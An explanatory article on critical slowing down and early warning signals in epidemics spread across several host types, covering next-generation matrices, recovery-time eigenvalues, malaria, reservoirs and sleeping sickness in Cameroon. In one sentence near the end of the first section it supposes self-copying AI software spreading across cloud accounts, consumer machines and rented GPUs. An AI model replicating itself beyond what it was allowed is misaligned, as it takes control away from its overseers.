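# Critical slowing down in epidemics that spread through several host types or places

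## Reproduction numbers, thresholds and slow recovery in a single population

Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a threshold. In an epidemic, the threshold is the point at which an infection becomes able to sustain itself in a population, and the disturbances are chance clusters of cases. If these clusters take longer and longer to die out, the threshold may be close. This slowing can begin before any large outbreak. Statistics that should change before the threshold is crossed are called early warning signals, and the two that researchers study most are variance and autocorrelation.

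Ecologists and climate scientists used these signals before epidemiologists did. According to the review *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021), O'Regan and Drake first derived them for epidemic models in 2013. The signals are appealing partly because they do not require a fitted model of the disease, which rarely exists for a new pathogen.

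In this theory, an infection is anything that one carrier can pass to another. The carriers are called hosts, and a host type is a class of hosts that behave alike, such as humans, mosquitoes or the residents of one town. The simplest case has a single host type.

### Chains of infection below the threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections caused by one infection. Cases double with each generation of transmission if R is 2 and halve if R is 0.5. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. Below it, chains of infection die out. Above it, they can sustain themselves, although any particular chain may still end early by chance.

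Cases can still occur when R is below 1, because infections keep arriving from outside, for example from animals, or from travellers where vaccination has eliminated a disease locally. Each arrival may infect a few others before transmission stops. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) uses the term "stuttering chain" for this pattern. Several well-known diseases spread this way in humans. *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* (Mummah, Hoff and colleagues, 2020) lists an R of 0.45 for the camel-borne coronavirus MERS, 0.48 for Nipah virus and 0.73 for Lassa virus.

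The average size of a chain follows from a short sum. The imported case causes R further cases on average, each of those causes R more, which makes R² in the next generation, and so on:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R)

The average chain has 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Exactly one case in each chain came from outside, so, as Mummah and colleagues point out, a fraction 1−R of all cases are imports and a fraction R caught the infection from someone else in the population.

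Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated R from the sizes of transmission chains. Using records of monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1980 to 1984, they estimated R at 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Detailed contact tracing from the same outbreaks gave the same estimate. Reported monkeypox has since risen about 20-fold, but we cannot tell from total case numbers whether people were catching it more often from animals or from each other. If the rate of infections from animals had stayed constant, the formula implies that R would have had to rise from 0.30 to about 0.965, close to the threshold of 1, to account for the increase.

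### Recovery time

Suppose that an infection lasts for a time D on average. Each current infection then ends at a rate of 1/D and causes new ones at a rate of R/D, so without imports the number infected shrinks at a rate of (1−R)/D. Adding m imported cases per week gives the equation for the average number infected, I, that Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017), in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, use in a slightly different notation:

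dI/dt = m − (1−R)I/D

When R is below 1, the number infected settles where imports balance losses, at mD/(1−R). Now suppose that a chance cluster adds x infections to this resting level. Imports already make up for the losses from the resting level, so only the excess changes:

dx/dt = −(1−R)x/D, which gives x(t) = x(0)·e^(−(1−R)t/D)

The recovery time is D/(1−R), when the exponent equals −1 and the excess has shrunk by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For an infection that lasts one week, the recovery time is 2 weeks at R = 0.5, 10 weeks at R = 0.9 and 100 weeks at R = 0.99. It is infinite at the threshold, R = 1.

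If a cluster adds 40 extra infections, an average of less than one extra infection remains after ten weeks at R = 0.5, compared with about 15 at R = 0.9 and about 36 at R = 0.99.

These are mostly not the same 40 people, since individuals still recover in a week whatever the value of R. Brett and colleagues explain that chains of infection get longer near the threshold because each infection almost replaces itself before it ends. This is also why the factor 1/(1−R) appears in both the average chain size and the population's recovery time.

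A single measurement of recovery time is not enough to tell how far away the threshold is unless the duration of infection, D, is also known. A recovery time of ten weeks could mean R = 0.9 for an infection that lasts one week, or R = 0.5 for one that lasts five. Most early-warning studies therefore look for a trend over time.

### Variance and autocorrelation

Health authorities have to rely on chance disturbances to study recovery, because they cannot add 40 infections to a town and watch what happens. These disturbances overlap, so the decay of any one is hard to see. The effect of slow recovery on the whole record is easier to detect.

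The standard model for this is the birth-death-immigration process, in which infected hosts infect others ("birth") or recover ("death") at random, and cases arrive at random from outside ("immigration"). The model assumes that there are always plenty of uninfected hosts. Unlike most epidemic models, it has an exact solution. This is useful because the usual approximation, which assumes bell-shaped noise around a steady average, becomes inaccurate when only a few hosts are infected, as is typical below the threshold.

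Variance is the average squared distance of the counts from their mean. Random infections and recoveries keep pushing the count away from its resting level, while recovery pulls it back. Drake, Brett and colleagues (2019), in *The statistics of epidemic transitions*, describe variance as the balance between the two. When the pull weakens and the pushes do not, deviations pile up. For the number infected at any one moment, the formula given by Brett, O’Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, comes to:

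variance = mD/(1−R)²

One factor of 1/(1−R) arises because more hosts are infected on average, so more random events occur. The other arises because the number infected returns more slowly to its average after a disturbance.

Autocorrelation measures how closely the count at one time resembles the count a fixed interval earlier. If disturbances vanish within days, this week's excess has little bearing on next week's. If they last for months, a high week usually follows a high week. For two counts separated by an interval δ:

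autocorrelation = e^(−(1−R)δ/D)

The exponent is the interval divided by the recovery time, so one can estimate the recovery time from the measured autocorrelation. The table applies these formulas to an infection that lasts one week, with one imported case per week.

| R | Average chain size | Recovery time (weeks) | Variance of number infected | Autocorrelation, one week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
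| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

Variance rises much more steeply, but it also depends on m, so doubling imports doubles the variance even if R stays the same. The formula for autocorrelation does not include imports, which makes autocorrelation a useful check. Brett, Drake and Rohani suggest also using it to detect changes in reporting, because better reporting would raise the average count but not the autocorrelation. This is probably too optimistic, because when surveillance catches only a small share of cases, chance in which cases get reported adds noise and lowers the autocorrelation. Southall and colleagues cite later work by O'Dea and Drake in which autocorrelation did respond to the share of cases reported.

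The formulas also assume a large population and a slowly changing R. In simulations by Brett, Drake and Rohani, smaller populations gave weaker signals because infection used up susceptible hosts and ended long chains of transmission early. With 100 people and immunity lasting years, the signals barely changed with R.

The signals also lag behind if R approaches the threshold too quickly for the counts to adjust. Suppose that R climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over 20 years and infections last a week. When R reaches 0.9, two years remain before the threshold and recovery takes ten weeks, so the counts have time to adjust. When R reaches 0.99, only about ten weeks remain, but recovery would take 100 weeks. The last rows of the table therefore describe a population held at those values of R for a long time.

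### How researchers score a signal

A disease record usually contains one count per week or month, but calculating a variance or an autocorrelation requires many counts. Researchers therefore use a moving window. They compute the statistic over, say, the first 100 weeks, then repeatedly shift the window by a week and recompute it to see how the statistic changes over time. Short windows give noisy estimates, while long ones mix data from different values of R. In one simulation by Brett, Drake and Rohani, R rose from 0 to 2 in ten years and changed by 0.38 within a single 100-week window.

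The usual test for a trend in the new series is Kendall's rank correlation with time, written τ. It compares every pair of values and asks whether the later one is higher:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / (all pairs)

Suppose the variance in five successive windows is 4, 6, 5, 9 and 12. Of the ten pairs, nine rise and one (6, then 5) falls, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. τ is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls.

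A high τ can arise without a real trend, because neighbouring windows share most of their data and a chance rise in one carries over into the next. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall’s τ*, showed this with 400 simulated records of a harvested population whose conditions never changed. They found a value of τ that only one record in ten would exceed by chance when the window covered 5% of the record. With a window covering half the record, about four in ten would exceed the same value. τ also depends on the period chosen, and can be near zero for a signal that climbs and then falls back.

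To judge whether a signal works, researchers need to know what values τ takes when R is not approaching the threshold. They simulate many records in which R climbs towards 1 and many in which it does not, and calculate τ for each. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen record from the first group has a higher τ than one from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means that a falling trend marks the approach to the threshold. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the value of τ that triggers an alarm and on how often real approaches to the threshold occur, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean that nine alarms in ten are correct.

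Brett and colleagues used this method in 2018 to test how much poor data would reduce its accuracy. They simulated a population of one million with one imported case per week, letting R rise from 0 to 1 over 20 years in one group of 1,000 runs and holding it at 0 in another. They turned the true counts into imperfect weekly or monthly case reports. The mean and the variance had AUCs close to 1 unless reporting was extremely erratic. In the most erratic setting they tried, ten true cases with a reporting rate of one in ten would produce no reports about 95% of the time.

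Autocorrelation was less robust. For week-long infections reported weekly, its AUC fell from 1.000 with complete reporting to 0.831 when fewer than 5% of cases were recorded. It performed worst when infections lasted longer than the reporting period, as when month-long infections were reported weekly.

These scores come from an easy comparison with records in which R = 0, so nobody infects anyone else. Brett and colleagues found no qualitative difference when they repeated the experiment with R held constant at 0.5. Southall and colleagues describe a harder test, in which the comparison records also change over time without nearing a threshold, perhaps because reporting has improved. Signals that performed very well against a steady background sometimes performed poorly on this test, which is closer to what a health agency would face.

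### Whose recovery to measure

So far we have considered only the number infected, but even in a single population we can also track the number susceptible. Drake and colleagues tracked both in a model of a disease under vaccination. As vaccine uptake increased, the variance of the number infected fell whether or not the threshold was near, while the variance of the number susceptible peaked close to the threshold.

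With several host types, it is harder to decide whose recovery to measure for early warning. Malaria passes between humans and mosquitoes, and infections last for different lengths of time in the two. Self-copying AI software might likewise spread among cloud accounts, consumer machines and rented graphics processors (GPUs), with copies surviving longer on some than on others. In such systems, R comes from the next-generation matrix, a table of who infects whom, and the slowest recovery comes from the dominant eigenvalue of the whole system. However, the available counts often cover only some of the hosts.

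## How the dominant eigenvalue sets recovery time when hosts are coupled

In a single population, R and the duration of infection are enough to calculate the recovery time. With several host types, a cluster that has almost died out in one type can return from another, so R and the recovery time depend on every route of infection. The calculation uses one table that counts infections by generation and another that gives rates of change per day or week.

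### Counting infections by generation

The next-generation matrix, K, has a row and a column for each host type. The entry in row i and column j is the average number of type i infections that one type j infection causes over its lifetime. In *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010) recommend calculating each entry by following one newly infected host and multiplying its chance of becoming infectious by the rate at which it then infects others and the time it stays infectious. The types can also be places. *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* applies the method to livestock populations connected by trade.

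Take two host types, A and B. An infection in A causes 0.6 further infections in A, an infection in B causes 0.3 in B, and each also causes b infections in the other type:

| | Caused by one A infection | Caused by one B infection |
|---|---|---|
| New A infections | 0.6 | b |
| New B infections | b | 0.3 |

Suppose that b is 0.5 and a chance cluster infects 100 hosts of type A. They cause 60 infections in A and 50 in B. The next generation has 0.6 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 61 infections in A and 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 45 in B. Repeating the calculation gives:

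| Generation | In A | In B | Total | Total ÷ previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 61 | 45 | 106 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 59 | 44 | 103 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 57 | 43 | 100 | 0.97 |

The mix soon settles at about 57% A and 43% B, and each generation is then 0.97 times the size of the one before. An eigenvector of K is a mix that K scales without changing its proportions, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. R is the largest eigenvalue, here 0.97.

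R is also an average, weighted by the settled mix of infections. An A infection causes 1.1 new infections in total and a B infection causes 0.8, so R is 0.57 × 1.1 + 0.43 × 0.8 = 0.97. This weighting is why Diekmann and colleagues define R as the number of new cases that one "typical" infected individual causes. In this example, the infection as a whole is below the threshold even though each A infection causes more than one new infection.

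For two host types, there is a formula for R:

R = ½ [K_AA + K_BB + √((K_AA − K_BB)² + 4·K_AB·K_BA)]

K_AB is the number of A infections caused by one B infection. With the values above, R = 0.45 + √(0.0225 + b²).

### From generations to weeks

K gives no information about how long a generation takes. For that we need the removal rates, which are the rates at which infections end through recovery or death. A table called Γ lists them along its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. The Jacobian, J, combines the two:

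J = (K − I)Γ

I is the identity matrix, with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If x_A and x_B are the extra infections above the resting level, and γ_A and γ_B are the removal rates, the formula is shorthand for two equations:

dx_A/dt = −(1 − K_AA)γ_A·x_A + K_AB·γ_B·x_B

dx_B/dt = K_BA·γ_A·x_A − (1 − K_BB)γ_B·x_B

With a single host type, J is just −(1−R)/D, the rate of recovery from the previous section.

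Each eigenvector of J is a mix of extra infections that shrinks or grows without changing its proportions, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which it does so. If the eigenvalue is negative, the mix shrinks, and its recovery time is 1 divided by the eigenvalue's absolute value. The dominant eigenvalue is the one with the largest real part, or the one closest to zero when all of them are negative. Its eigenvector is the slow mode, the mix of infections that takes longest to fade.

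In the example, let infections last one week on average in both types, so that both removal rates are 1 per week. At b = 0.5, the eigenvalues of J are −0.028 and −1.072 per week, giving recovery times of about 36 weeks and just under one week. The cluster of 100 infections in A is the sum of two parts:

- a slow part, with 64 extra infections in A and 48 in B
- a fast part, with 36 extra in A and 48 too few in B

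At the start, the shortfall in B cancels the excess, so B has no extra infections. The fast part is gone within a few weeks. After ten weeks, about 49 extra infections remain in A and 36 in B. If A had been on its own, fewer than two of the original 100 would remain.

### Why both tables give the same threshold

If R = 1, K leaves some mix of infections v unchanged, so Kv = v and (K − I)v = 0. Dividing each entry of v by that type's removal rate gives x = Γ⁻¹v, which satisfies Jx = 0, so J has an eigenvalue of zero. When the numbers infected are in the proportions given by x, new infections balance removals in every host type and the numbers stay constant. The same steps in reverse show that K has an eigenvalue of 1 whenever J has an eigenvalue of zero.

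The remaining step is to show that no other eigenvalue of J becomes positive first. Diekmann and colleagues prove this by comparing the real epidemic with a hypothetical one in which every transmission rate is divided by R, so that its reproduction number is exactly 1. They show that the hypothetical epidemic's dominant eigenvalue is zero. When R is below 1, the real epidemic has less transmission than the hypothetical one, so its dominant eigenvalue must be negative. By the same argument, it must be positive when R is above 1. The proof works because no entry in K is negative, which means that an extra infection in one type never reduces infections in another.

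This result applies when J tracks only infected hosts. O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, call the eigenvalue that reaches zero at the threshold the "informative eigenvalue" and use its size to measure the distance to the threshold. In their model, which also tracks susceptible people, infections last 22 days and people live for 50 years on average. A disturbance in the number susceptible therefore takes about 50 years to fade. Disturbances in the number infected fade faster than that until R exceeds about 0.999, so below that value the dominant eigenvalue reflects births and deaths rather than the distance to the threshold.

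### Two hosts that need each other

Without cross-infection, A recovers in 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 weeks and B in 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.4 weeks. The table shows the effect of increasing cross-infection while everything within each host type stays the same.

| Cross-infection, b | R | Slow recovery time (weeks) | Fast recovery time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
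| 0.4 | 0.88 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 36 | 0.9 |
| 0.52 | 0.99 | 114 | 0.9 |
| 0.53 | 1.00 | no recovery | 0.9 |

Only one of the two recovery times lengthens. The other becomes slightly shorter, which matters when deciding what to measure.

The threshold at b = 0.53 can be found without any eigenvalues, using the average chain size from the single-host case. One infection that enters A starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 infections there. Each of these causes b infections in B, each of which starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. Each infection in those chains causes b infections back in A. One infection entering A therefore leads to 2.5 × b × 1.43 × b = b²/0.28 infections re-entering A. The epidemic can sustain itself when this number reaches 1, at b = √0.28 ≈ 0.53. For any two host types that cannot sustain the infection alone, the threshold is at:

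K_AB·K_BA = (1 − K_AA)(1 − K_BB)

In this example, the infection can sustain itself only if cross-infection is unusually strong. In *Are All Hosts Created Equal?*, Fenton, Streicker and colleagues (2015) studied parasites that hosts release into the environment, for example as eggs or spores. If two species pick up parasites equally from a single shared pool, the infection can sustain itself once their separate values of R add up to 1. Ours add up to only 0.9, so A and B would each have to catch the infection about 25% more readily from the other type than from their own. Fenton and colleagues set this case aside as probably rare. Two species with R values of 0.6 each would reach the threshold with transmission between species only two-thirds as strong as transmission within them.

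Strong cross-infection is normal, however, when an infection has to alternate between hosts, as malaria does between humans and mosquitoes.

### Humans and mosquitoes

O'Regan, Lillie and Drake (2015), in *Leading indicators of mosquito-borne disease elimination*, use a standard malaria model in which infected humans recover at a rate of 0.01 per day and mosquitoes die at 0.1 per day. Human infections therefore last 100 days on average, and mosquito infections last 10. If one infected human infects 3 mosquitoes and one infected mosquito infects 0.3 humans, each human infection leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new human infections over one human-mosquito-human cycle.

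Three mosquitoes in 100 days is 0.03 per day, and 0.3 humans in 10 days is also 0.03 per day. The extra infections in humans, H, and in mosquitoes, M, therefore follow:

dH/dt = −0.01H + 0.03M

dM/dt = 0.03H − 0.1M

The eigenvalues satisfy (λ + 0.01)(λ + 0.1) = 0.0009 and are about −0.00092 and −0.109 per day, so the recovery times are 1,091 days and 9 days.

We can roughly check the longer time by counting transmission cycles. A full cycle takes about 110 days, with 100 in the human and 10 in the mosquito, and infections fall by a tenth in each cycle. They therefore take about ten cycles, or 1,100 days, to fall by a factor of 2.7.

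Both recovery times appear after a single disturbance. If 30 extra mosquitoes become infected, most die within two weeks. After 40 days, about 3 extra infected mosquitoes remain, and there are about 8 extra infected humans. This mix is the slow mode, and it takes three years to shrink by a factor of 2.7.

Now suppose that humans recover in 10 days but still infect 3 mosquitoes each in that time. K and R are unchanged, but the slow recovery time falls from 1,091 days to 195. As in a single population, calculating the recovery time requires knowing both R and how long infections last. Diekmann and colleagues likewise note that a high R does not necessarily mean an epidemic grows fast.

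A latent period, the delay before infected hosts become infectious, also lengthens recovery. In a single population with R = 0.9 and one week of infectiousness, adding a latent period that averages one week raises the recovery time from 10 weeks to about 19. The latent period adds a row and a column to J, because latent and infectious hosts behave differently, but adds nothing to K, because becoming infectious is not a new infection.

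### R per cycle or its square root

In the malaria example, the largest eigenvalue of K is √0.9, or about 0.95, rather than 0.9, because human-to-mosquito and mosquito-to-human transmission are separate generations in K. Infections therefore fall by about 5% per generation and 10% per full cycle. Diekmann and colleagues obtain a square root in the same way for a sexually transmitted infection that passes only between women and men. O'Regan and colleagues define R over the full cycle, so their R has no square root.

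The two definitions of R are useful for different control measures. With the values that O'Regan and colleagues use before any control, R is 225 per cycle, or 15 if we take the square root. Mosquito numbers enter the formula for R per cycle once, so they would have to fall 225-fold to reach the threshold. The biting rate enters twice, because a mosquito has to bite once to catch the parasite and again to pass it on, so it would have to fall only 15-fold.

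Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, explain that the value of R depends on what counts as reproduction. In their simplest example, a cell survives to divide with probability p. If both resulting cells count as offspring, R is 2p. If one counts as the surviving mother and the other as her daughter, R is p/(1 − p). At p = 0.4, the two definitions give 0.8 and 0.67, but both give 1 at p = 0.5, the threshold between population decline and growth.

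*The Failure of R0* has a more artificial example that adds the same number to the rates of new infection and removal. If each infected host causes 0.5 infections per week and the removal rate is 1 per week, then R = 0.5. Adding 5 to both rates raises R to 5.5/6, or about 0.92, even though the number infected changes exactly as before.

The threshold is at R = 1 under all of these definitions, but the distance below 1 depends on the definition. An R of 0.9 in one malaria study and 0.95 in another may describe the same situation. The eigenvalues of J do not have this ambiguity, because they are rates of change in the numbers infected.

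### Reservoirs and dead-end hosts

Suppose now that A infects B but B never infects A. K_AB is then zero, and the eigenvalues of K are 0.6 and 0.3 however many B infections each A infection causes. The recovery times are 2.5 and 1.4 weeks, the same as for separate populations. If each A infection causes five B infections, one imported case in A leads on average to 2.5 infections in A and about 18 in B. The threshold is also unchanged, because the infection can sustain itself only if A or B could sustain it alone.

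A dead-end host can catch an infection but not pass it on, so its column in K contains only zeros. Infections in dead-end hosts still decline slowly if infection is fading slowly in the hosts that infect them. Dead-end hosts may account for most recorded cases, but they affect R only if they change transmission among the other hosts. For example, an animal that mosquitoes bite but cannot catch the parasite from may draw bites away from animals that would pass it on. Ecologists call this the dilution effect.

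People often call the source of such infections a reservoir. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2002) defines a reservoir in relation to a target population, the one we want to protect. The reservoir consists of one or more connected populations or environments that can maintain the infection permanently and pass it to the target. A population that can maintain the infection alone is a maintenance population. Several populations that can maintain it only together form a maintenance community, as A and B would if b were above 0.53.

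This definition is stricter than R > 1. Haydon and colleagues require a maintenance population to be larger than a critical community size, below which chance eventually eliminates the infection. A small population can therefore have an R above 1 and still lose the infection.

Case counts do not show which populations maintain an infection. In Zimbabwe, jackals made up more than a quarter of confirmed rabies cases in animals, and dogs could maintain rabies without them. Haydon and colleagues asked whether jackals could also maintain it without dogs. Models suggested that jackals probably could not, but other researchers argued that they might sustain epidemics in certain areas. Haydon and colleagues proposed testing this by vaccinating dogs on a large scale and seeing whether rabies persisted in jackals.

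Fenton and colleagues sort pairs of host species by whether each could sustain the infection alone. If only one could, control has to reach that species, and treating only the other will not eliminate the infection. If both could, control has to reach both. If they can sustain it only together, reducing transmission enough in either one will end the epidemic.

They applied this method to eight parasites in communities of up to four rodent species and found that a single species was often responsible for persistence, even when several were infected. Similarly, a preprint by a team including Johnson and Briggs reports that one host species could maintain an amphibian pathogen in 91% of the groups of connected habitats they studied. A species can dominate for different reasons. *Differential sources of host species heterogeneity influence the transmission and control* (Streicker, Fenton and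 Pedersen, 2013) distinguishes species that are often infected, species that are abundant and species in which each infected animal is especially infectious.

Sleeping sickness in Bipindi, Cameroon, may be a case where several hosts matter. Tsetse flies spread the parasite, and the West African form has often been considered a mainly human disease. Funk, Nishiura and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Transmission Cycles at the Human-Animal Interface*, estimated K from the share of each species infected and the share of fly bites that each received. They then calculated what R would be if the flies could bite only certain hosts:

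| Hosts available to the flies | Estimated R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.5 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Domestic animals | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Humans and domestic animals | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Wild animals | 0.8 | 0.6–1.2 |
| All animals | 1.0 | 0.8–1.3 |
| All hosts | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 |

These values use the square-root definition, so their squares add up. For humans and domestic animals together, the value is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.7.

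The evidence that humans could not maintain the infection alone is fairly strong. When Funk and colleagues allowed flies to keep returning to the same kind of host, a human-only cycle became plausible only if a fly switched hosts less than once a year, but flies live for about a month. It is much less certain whether animals could maintain the infection without humans, and the estimated probability that they could is 0.46. The overall R of 1.1 partly reflects the method's assumption that the infection was already persisting at a steady level. Some animal samples were also tiny. For one monkey species, only five animals were sampled, and one was infected.

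Later research has not settled the role of animals. *Prevalence of blood and skin trypanosomes in domestic and wild fauna* reports the parasite in 7.6% of animals at Bipindi and a second site, Campo, where few people had been diagnosed. It also warns that the test may have given false positives. The review *Do Cryptic Reservoirs Threaten Gambiense-Sleeping Sickness Elimination?* concludes that animals' importance is still poorly understood and may vary by place.

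## Why the counts from one host type can miss the approach

The slowest recovery time is a property of the whole system, but disease records usually cover only one host type. For malaria, health agencies mostly count sick people, not infected mosquitoes. Whether these counts show critical slowing down near the threshold depends on how strongly the slow mode affects the host type being counted, and on which host types random disturbances affect.

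### Several decay rates in one record

In a single population, the autocorrelation between two counts falls along one exponential curve as the interval between them grows. With several host types, each disturbance splits into parts that fade at different rates, as the cluster of 100 infections did in the previous section. The autocorrelation of each host type is then a weighted sum of exponentials, one for each eigenvalue. For two host types and an interval δ:

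autocorrelation = p·e^(−δ/T_slow) + (1 − p)·e^(−δ/T_fast)

Both host types have the same two recovery times, T_slow and T_fast, but each has its own weight p on the slow mode. The autocorrelation of a host type's counts rises as the threshold approaches if p is close to 1, but hardly changes if p is close to 0, because the counts then follow the fast mode.

The weights depend on both the eigenvectors and the noise, meaning the random disturbances that keep striking each host type. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, separates the two roles. Each mode has a right eigenvector, which gives the size of the mode in each host type, and a left eigenvector, which gives how strongly a disturbance in each host type sets the mode off. Let v_ik be the size of mode k in host type i, and let r_k be the rate at which the mode fades, or 1 divided by its recovery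 time. The weight of mode k in host type i is then:

p_ik = (v_ik / C_ii) · Σ_l v_il·β_kl / (r_k + r_l)

C_ii is the variance of host type i. β_kl combines the noise with the left eigenvectors of modes k and l, and measures how strongly the noise excites the two modes together. The weights for each host type add up to 1, although some can be negative.

The formula is much simpler if J is symmetric and the noise is independent and equally strong in each host type. The left and right eigenvectors are then the same, and with each scaled to length 1, a mode's weight is proportional to v_ik² times its recovery time. A mode can therefore stand out in a host type because it involves many of those hosts or because it lasts a long time.

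### A weakly connected pair

Suppose there are two host types, and infections in both last one week on average. Each infection in one type causes 0.05 infections in the other. Each type 2 infection also causes 0.3 infections in type 2. The number of type 1 infections that each type 1 infection causes, its "own value" in the table, rises from 0.5 towards the threshold of about 0.996. The noise is equally strong in the two types and independent between them.

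| Type 1's own value | R | Slow recovery time (weeks) | Type 1 autocorrelation, one week apart | Type 2 autocorrelation, one week apart | Slow mode's share of type 2's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 22 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 156 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 36% |

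As type 1's own value rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the slow recovery time grows more than tenfold. Type 1's autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.95, but type 2's rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

At 0.95, the slow mode has a size of 0.997 in type 1 and 0.076 in type 2. For type 2, squaring 0.076 and multiplying by the recovery time of 21.7 weeks gives 0.126. For the fast mode, the squared size is 0.994 and the recovery time is 1.42 weeks, which gives 1.41. The slow mode therefore supplies 0.126/(0.126 + 1.41), or about 8%, of type 2's variance.

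That share was also about 8% at the start. As type 1 slows down, the slow mode lasts longer, which makes it more visible everywhere, but it also becomes more concentrated in type 1, and its size in type 2 falls from 0.23 to 0.076. These two effects roughly cancel until R is very close to 1.

An analyst who had only the type 2 counts, and treated type 2 as a single population with week-long infections, would conclude that R had risen from 0.31 to 0.37. The true rise would be from 0.51 to 0.95. The change in autocorrelation would also be hard to detect because it is so small. With 100 weekly counts, an autocorrelation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly three times the change. Even with 20 years of weekly counts, the standard error is about 0.03, roughly as large as the change.

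Comparing counts further apart in time helps a little, because the fast part has disappeared by then. Type 2's autocorrelation at ten weeks rises from about 0.001 to 0.05, but its standard error is about 0.04 even with 20 years of data at a constant R.

The signal eventually reaches type 2, but it arrives late. Masuda shows that, close enough to the threshold, the slow mode accounts for nearly all the variance of every host type that takes part in it, if the noise sets it off. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) studied a measurement that mixes one component approaching a threshold with another that fluctuates steadily. The steady component hid the rise in variance and autocorrelation until the system was very near the threshold. They also showed that mistaking the mixture for the critical component alone makes the threshold seem further away than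 it is.

For illustration, they treated a signal as detectable once it was 50% above its starting level. In the example, type 1's variance reaches that level at R = 0.67 and type 2's at R = 0.993. If R climbed evenly from 0 to 1 over 20 years, type 1's warning would come more than six years before the threshold and type 2's about seven weeks before. Even seven weeks is optimistic, because the recovery time is more than two years by then and the counts could not adjust quickly enough to give the signal.

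Stronger cross-infection makes type 2 much more informative. If each infection caused 0.2 infections in the other type instead of 0.05, type 2's autocorrelation would rise from 0.54 to 0.76 over the same range of R.

At the other extreme, suppose that animals infect humans but humans never infect animals. If human-to-human transmission approaches its threshold, the slow mode has zero weight in the animal counts, so they show no sign of it. If transmission among animals approaches its threshold instead, fluctuations in human cases will also decay more slowly, because fluctuations in animal infections carry over to them.

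### Where the disturbances strike

The example assumes equal noise in both host types, which is convenient but not very realistic. The next table changes only the noise. All values are one-week autocorrelations in type 2.

| Source of the noise | Type 1's own value = 0.5 | Type 1's own value = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances in type 2 only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal, independent disturbances in both | 0.50 | 0.53 |
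| Chance infections and recoveries, one import per week into each type | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Disturbances in type 1 only | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The third row is closest to the birth-death-immigration process used for a single population. As type 1 nears the threshold, more of its hosts are infected, so more random events occur there and more of the resulting fluctuations reach type 2. Assuming equal noise therefore makes type 2 look less informative than it would be in many epidemics. Type 1 is still far better to watch, since its variance in the third row rises more than 100-fold while type 2's triples.

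When disturbances strike only type 1, type 2 has the higher autocorrelation because it receives a smoothed version of type 1's fluctuations. But its autocorrelation is already 0.88 when R is 0.51, so a high value could be a false alarm. Type 2's fluctuations are also so small that reporting errors could easily hide them. Their variance is about 240 times smaller than when both types receive equal noise if R is 0.51, and still about 15 times smaller if R is 0.95.

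*When and Where We Can Expect to See Early Warning Signals* (2021) makes the same point about communities of species. The strength of a species' signal depends on its relation to both the noise and the way the system responds to that noise. The paper suggests this may be one reason early warning signals so often fail to appear before a collapse.

### Measuring the distance from infected counts

O'Dea and colleagues turned this theory into a way to measure how far an epidemic is from its threshold. They look for the informative eigenvalue, the one that reaches zero at the threshold, rather than simply the slowest decay in the records, because that decay could come from population turnover through births and deaths.

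Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate the autocorrelation of a record over a wide range of intervals.
2. Fit two curves to it, one that decays exponentially and one that oscillates as it decays.
3. Keep the curve that fits better after a penalty for its extra parameters, or give no estimate if neither fits well enough.
4. Use the fitted decay rate, combined with the frequency if the curve oscillates, as the distance to the threshold.

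The distance is a rate rather than a value of R. If the fitted curve falls by a factor of 2.7 every 20 weeks, the distance is 0.05 per week. The method works only if the informative eigenvalue dominates the record, so O'Dea and colleagues also calculated which kinds of noise would make it dominate for each variable.

They tested the method on a simulated disease in a population of 10 million, with occasional infections from outside. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets, each with 1,040 weekly observations (about 20 years). They estimated the distance once from the number infected and once from the number susceptible, then compared both estimates with the true value.

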